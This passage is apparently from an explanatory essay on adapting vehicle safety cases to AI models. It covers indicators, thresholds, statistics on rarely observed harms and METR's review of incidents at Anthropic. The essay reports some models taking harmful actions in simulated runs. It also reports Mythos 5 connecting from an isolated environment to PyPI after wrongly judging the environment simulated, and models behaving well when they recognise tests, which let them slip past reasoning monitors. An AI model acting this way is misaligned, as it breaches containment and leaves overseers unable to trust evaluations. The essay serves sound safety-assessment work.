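METR is investigating the incidents under an agreement with Anthropic that initially runs for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. With this access, METR could check an indicator like this one from end to end, if Anthropic keeps the logs.

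### What carries over from vehicles

The best reason to use UL 4600's scheme for AI models, as for cars, is that the developer has to say in advance what would prove each claim wrong. A single connection would disprove the claim "No isolated environment will connect to an outside system", whereas almost any result is compatible with "The risk is very low".

A reviewer can check much of this without publishing secrets. METR could confirm that a log exists, that someone tested it and that the count was zero, then publish only the claim, the threshold, the result and the date, without revealing the partner's name or how the network works. Developers have good reasons to keep some details private, since describing a weak safeguard could help an attacker. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers who withhold evidence should at least disclose that it exists and explain its role in the argument.

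This works less well for claims about what a model does in ordinary use. The developer of a self-driving car can restrict it to an operational design domain that excludes snow or unpaved roads. People use a general-purpose model for medical questions, legal drafts, software and much else that its developer never tested. Even DeepMind's limit of "internal deployment" left the reviewers unsure whether it meant one research division or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. An indicator that is reliable for programming tasks may be a poor guide to how the same model handles a company's accounts.

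Vehicles have a milder version of this problem. Koopman's 2025 slides point out that road environments change and may be impossible to define in full. But a city has a limited number of streets, and a car can usually detect when it has left its permitted area. AI developers can get closer to this situation by making narrower claims, for example about one product with a fixed set of tools.

Harm from a model can also go unnoticed. A collision leaves damage and usually a witness, whereas a subtle flaw that a model puts into a program may lead to a security breach years later without anyone connecting the two. If people noticed only one harm in ten, there would be a 35 per cent chance that they missed all of the first ten. In that case, a lagging indicator would show zero, and the developer would have nothing to compare its leading indicators with. Crash data can miss harm too, such as when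 a robotaxi delays an ambulance, but crashes give car developers a reasonably firm count to start from.

Many of the thresholds are also hard to set. A car developer can start with human crash rates, although Koopman warns that these vary. No comparable figure exists for how often an AI agent may act recklessly. Anthropic's newer models still took harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, and the company says it is difficult to know how concerning this is because of uncertainty about the test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* finds a related weakness in published safety cases, which often claim that a model is no worse than some baseline without establishing that the baseline is safe.

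Waiting for data wouldn't help with the worst harms. Suppose a safety case allowed one severe incident every 100 years. A model that averaged one a year would still have about a 72 per cent chance of causing none in DeepMind's four-month period. Car developers have the same problem with deaths, but they can combine data from millions of similar miles, while an AI developer may replace the model before it has a comparable record.

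Models that can recognise tests create a further difficulty, because a good result may mean only that the model behaves well when it seems to be being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh such a result alongside the findings on the model's awareness of being evaluated.

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the statistical "rule of three" gives 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If the model behaved well on 900 of them because it recognised them as tests, only the other 100 would be evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and that upper limit would rise to about 3 per cent. In practice, the developer wouldn't know which 100 those were.

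A simulation can also make a model look more harmful than it would be in deployment. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so they might behave better on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated the same thing during the actual incident, when it was false.

Volkswagen engineers programmed the software in the company's diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and make the cars run cleaner during them. Investigators could look for that code and the people who wrote it. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so an assessor has no equivalent code to look for.

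An assessor can reduce the problem by preferring measurements that don't depend on a model's account of its situation. New monitors that Anthropic tried, which read a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A network log would still have recorded the connection to PyPI. Developers can keep similar records of payments, deleted files and changes to software, but they have no such record for a claim that a model gives honest advice.
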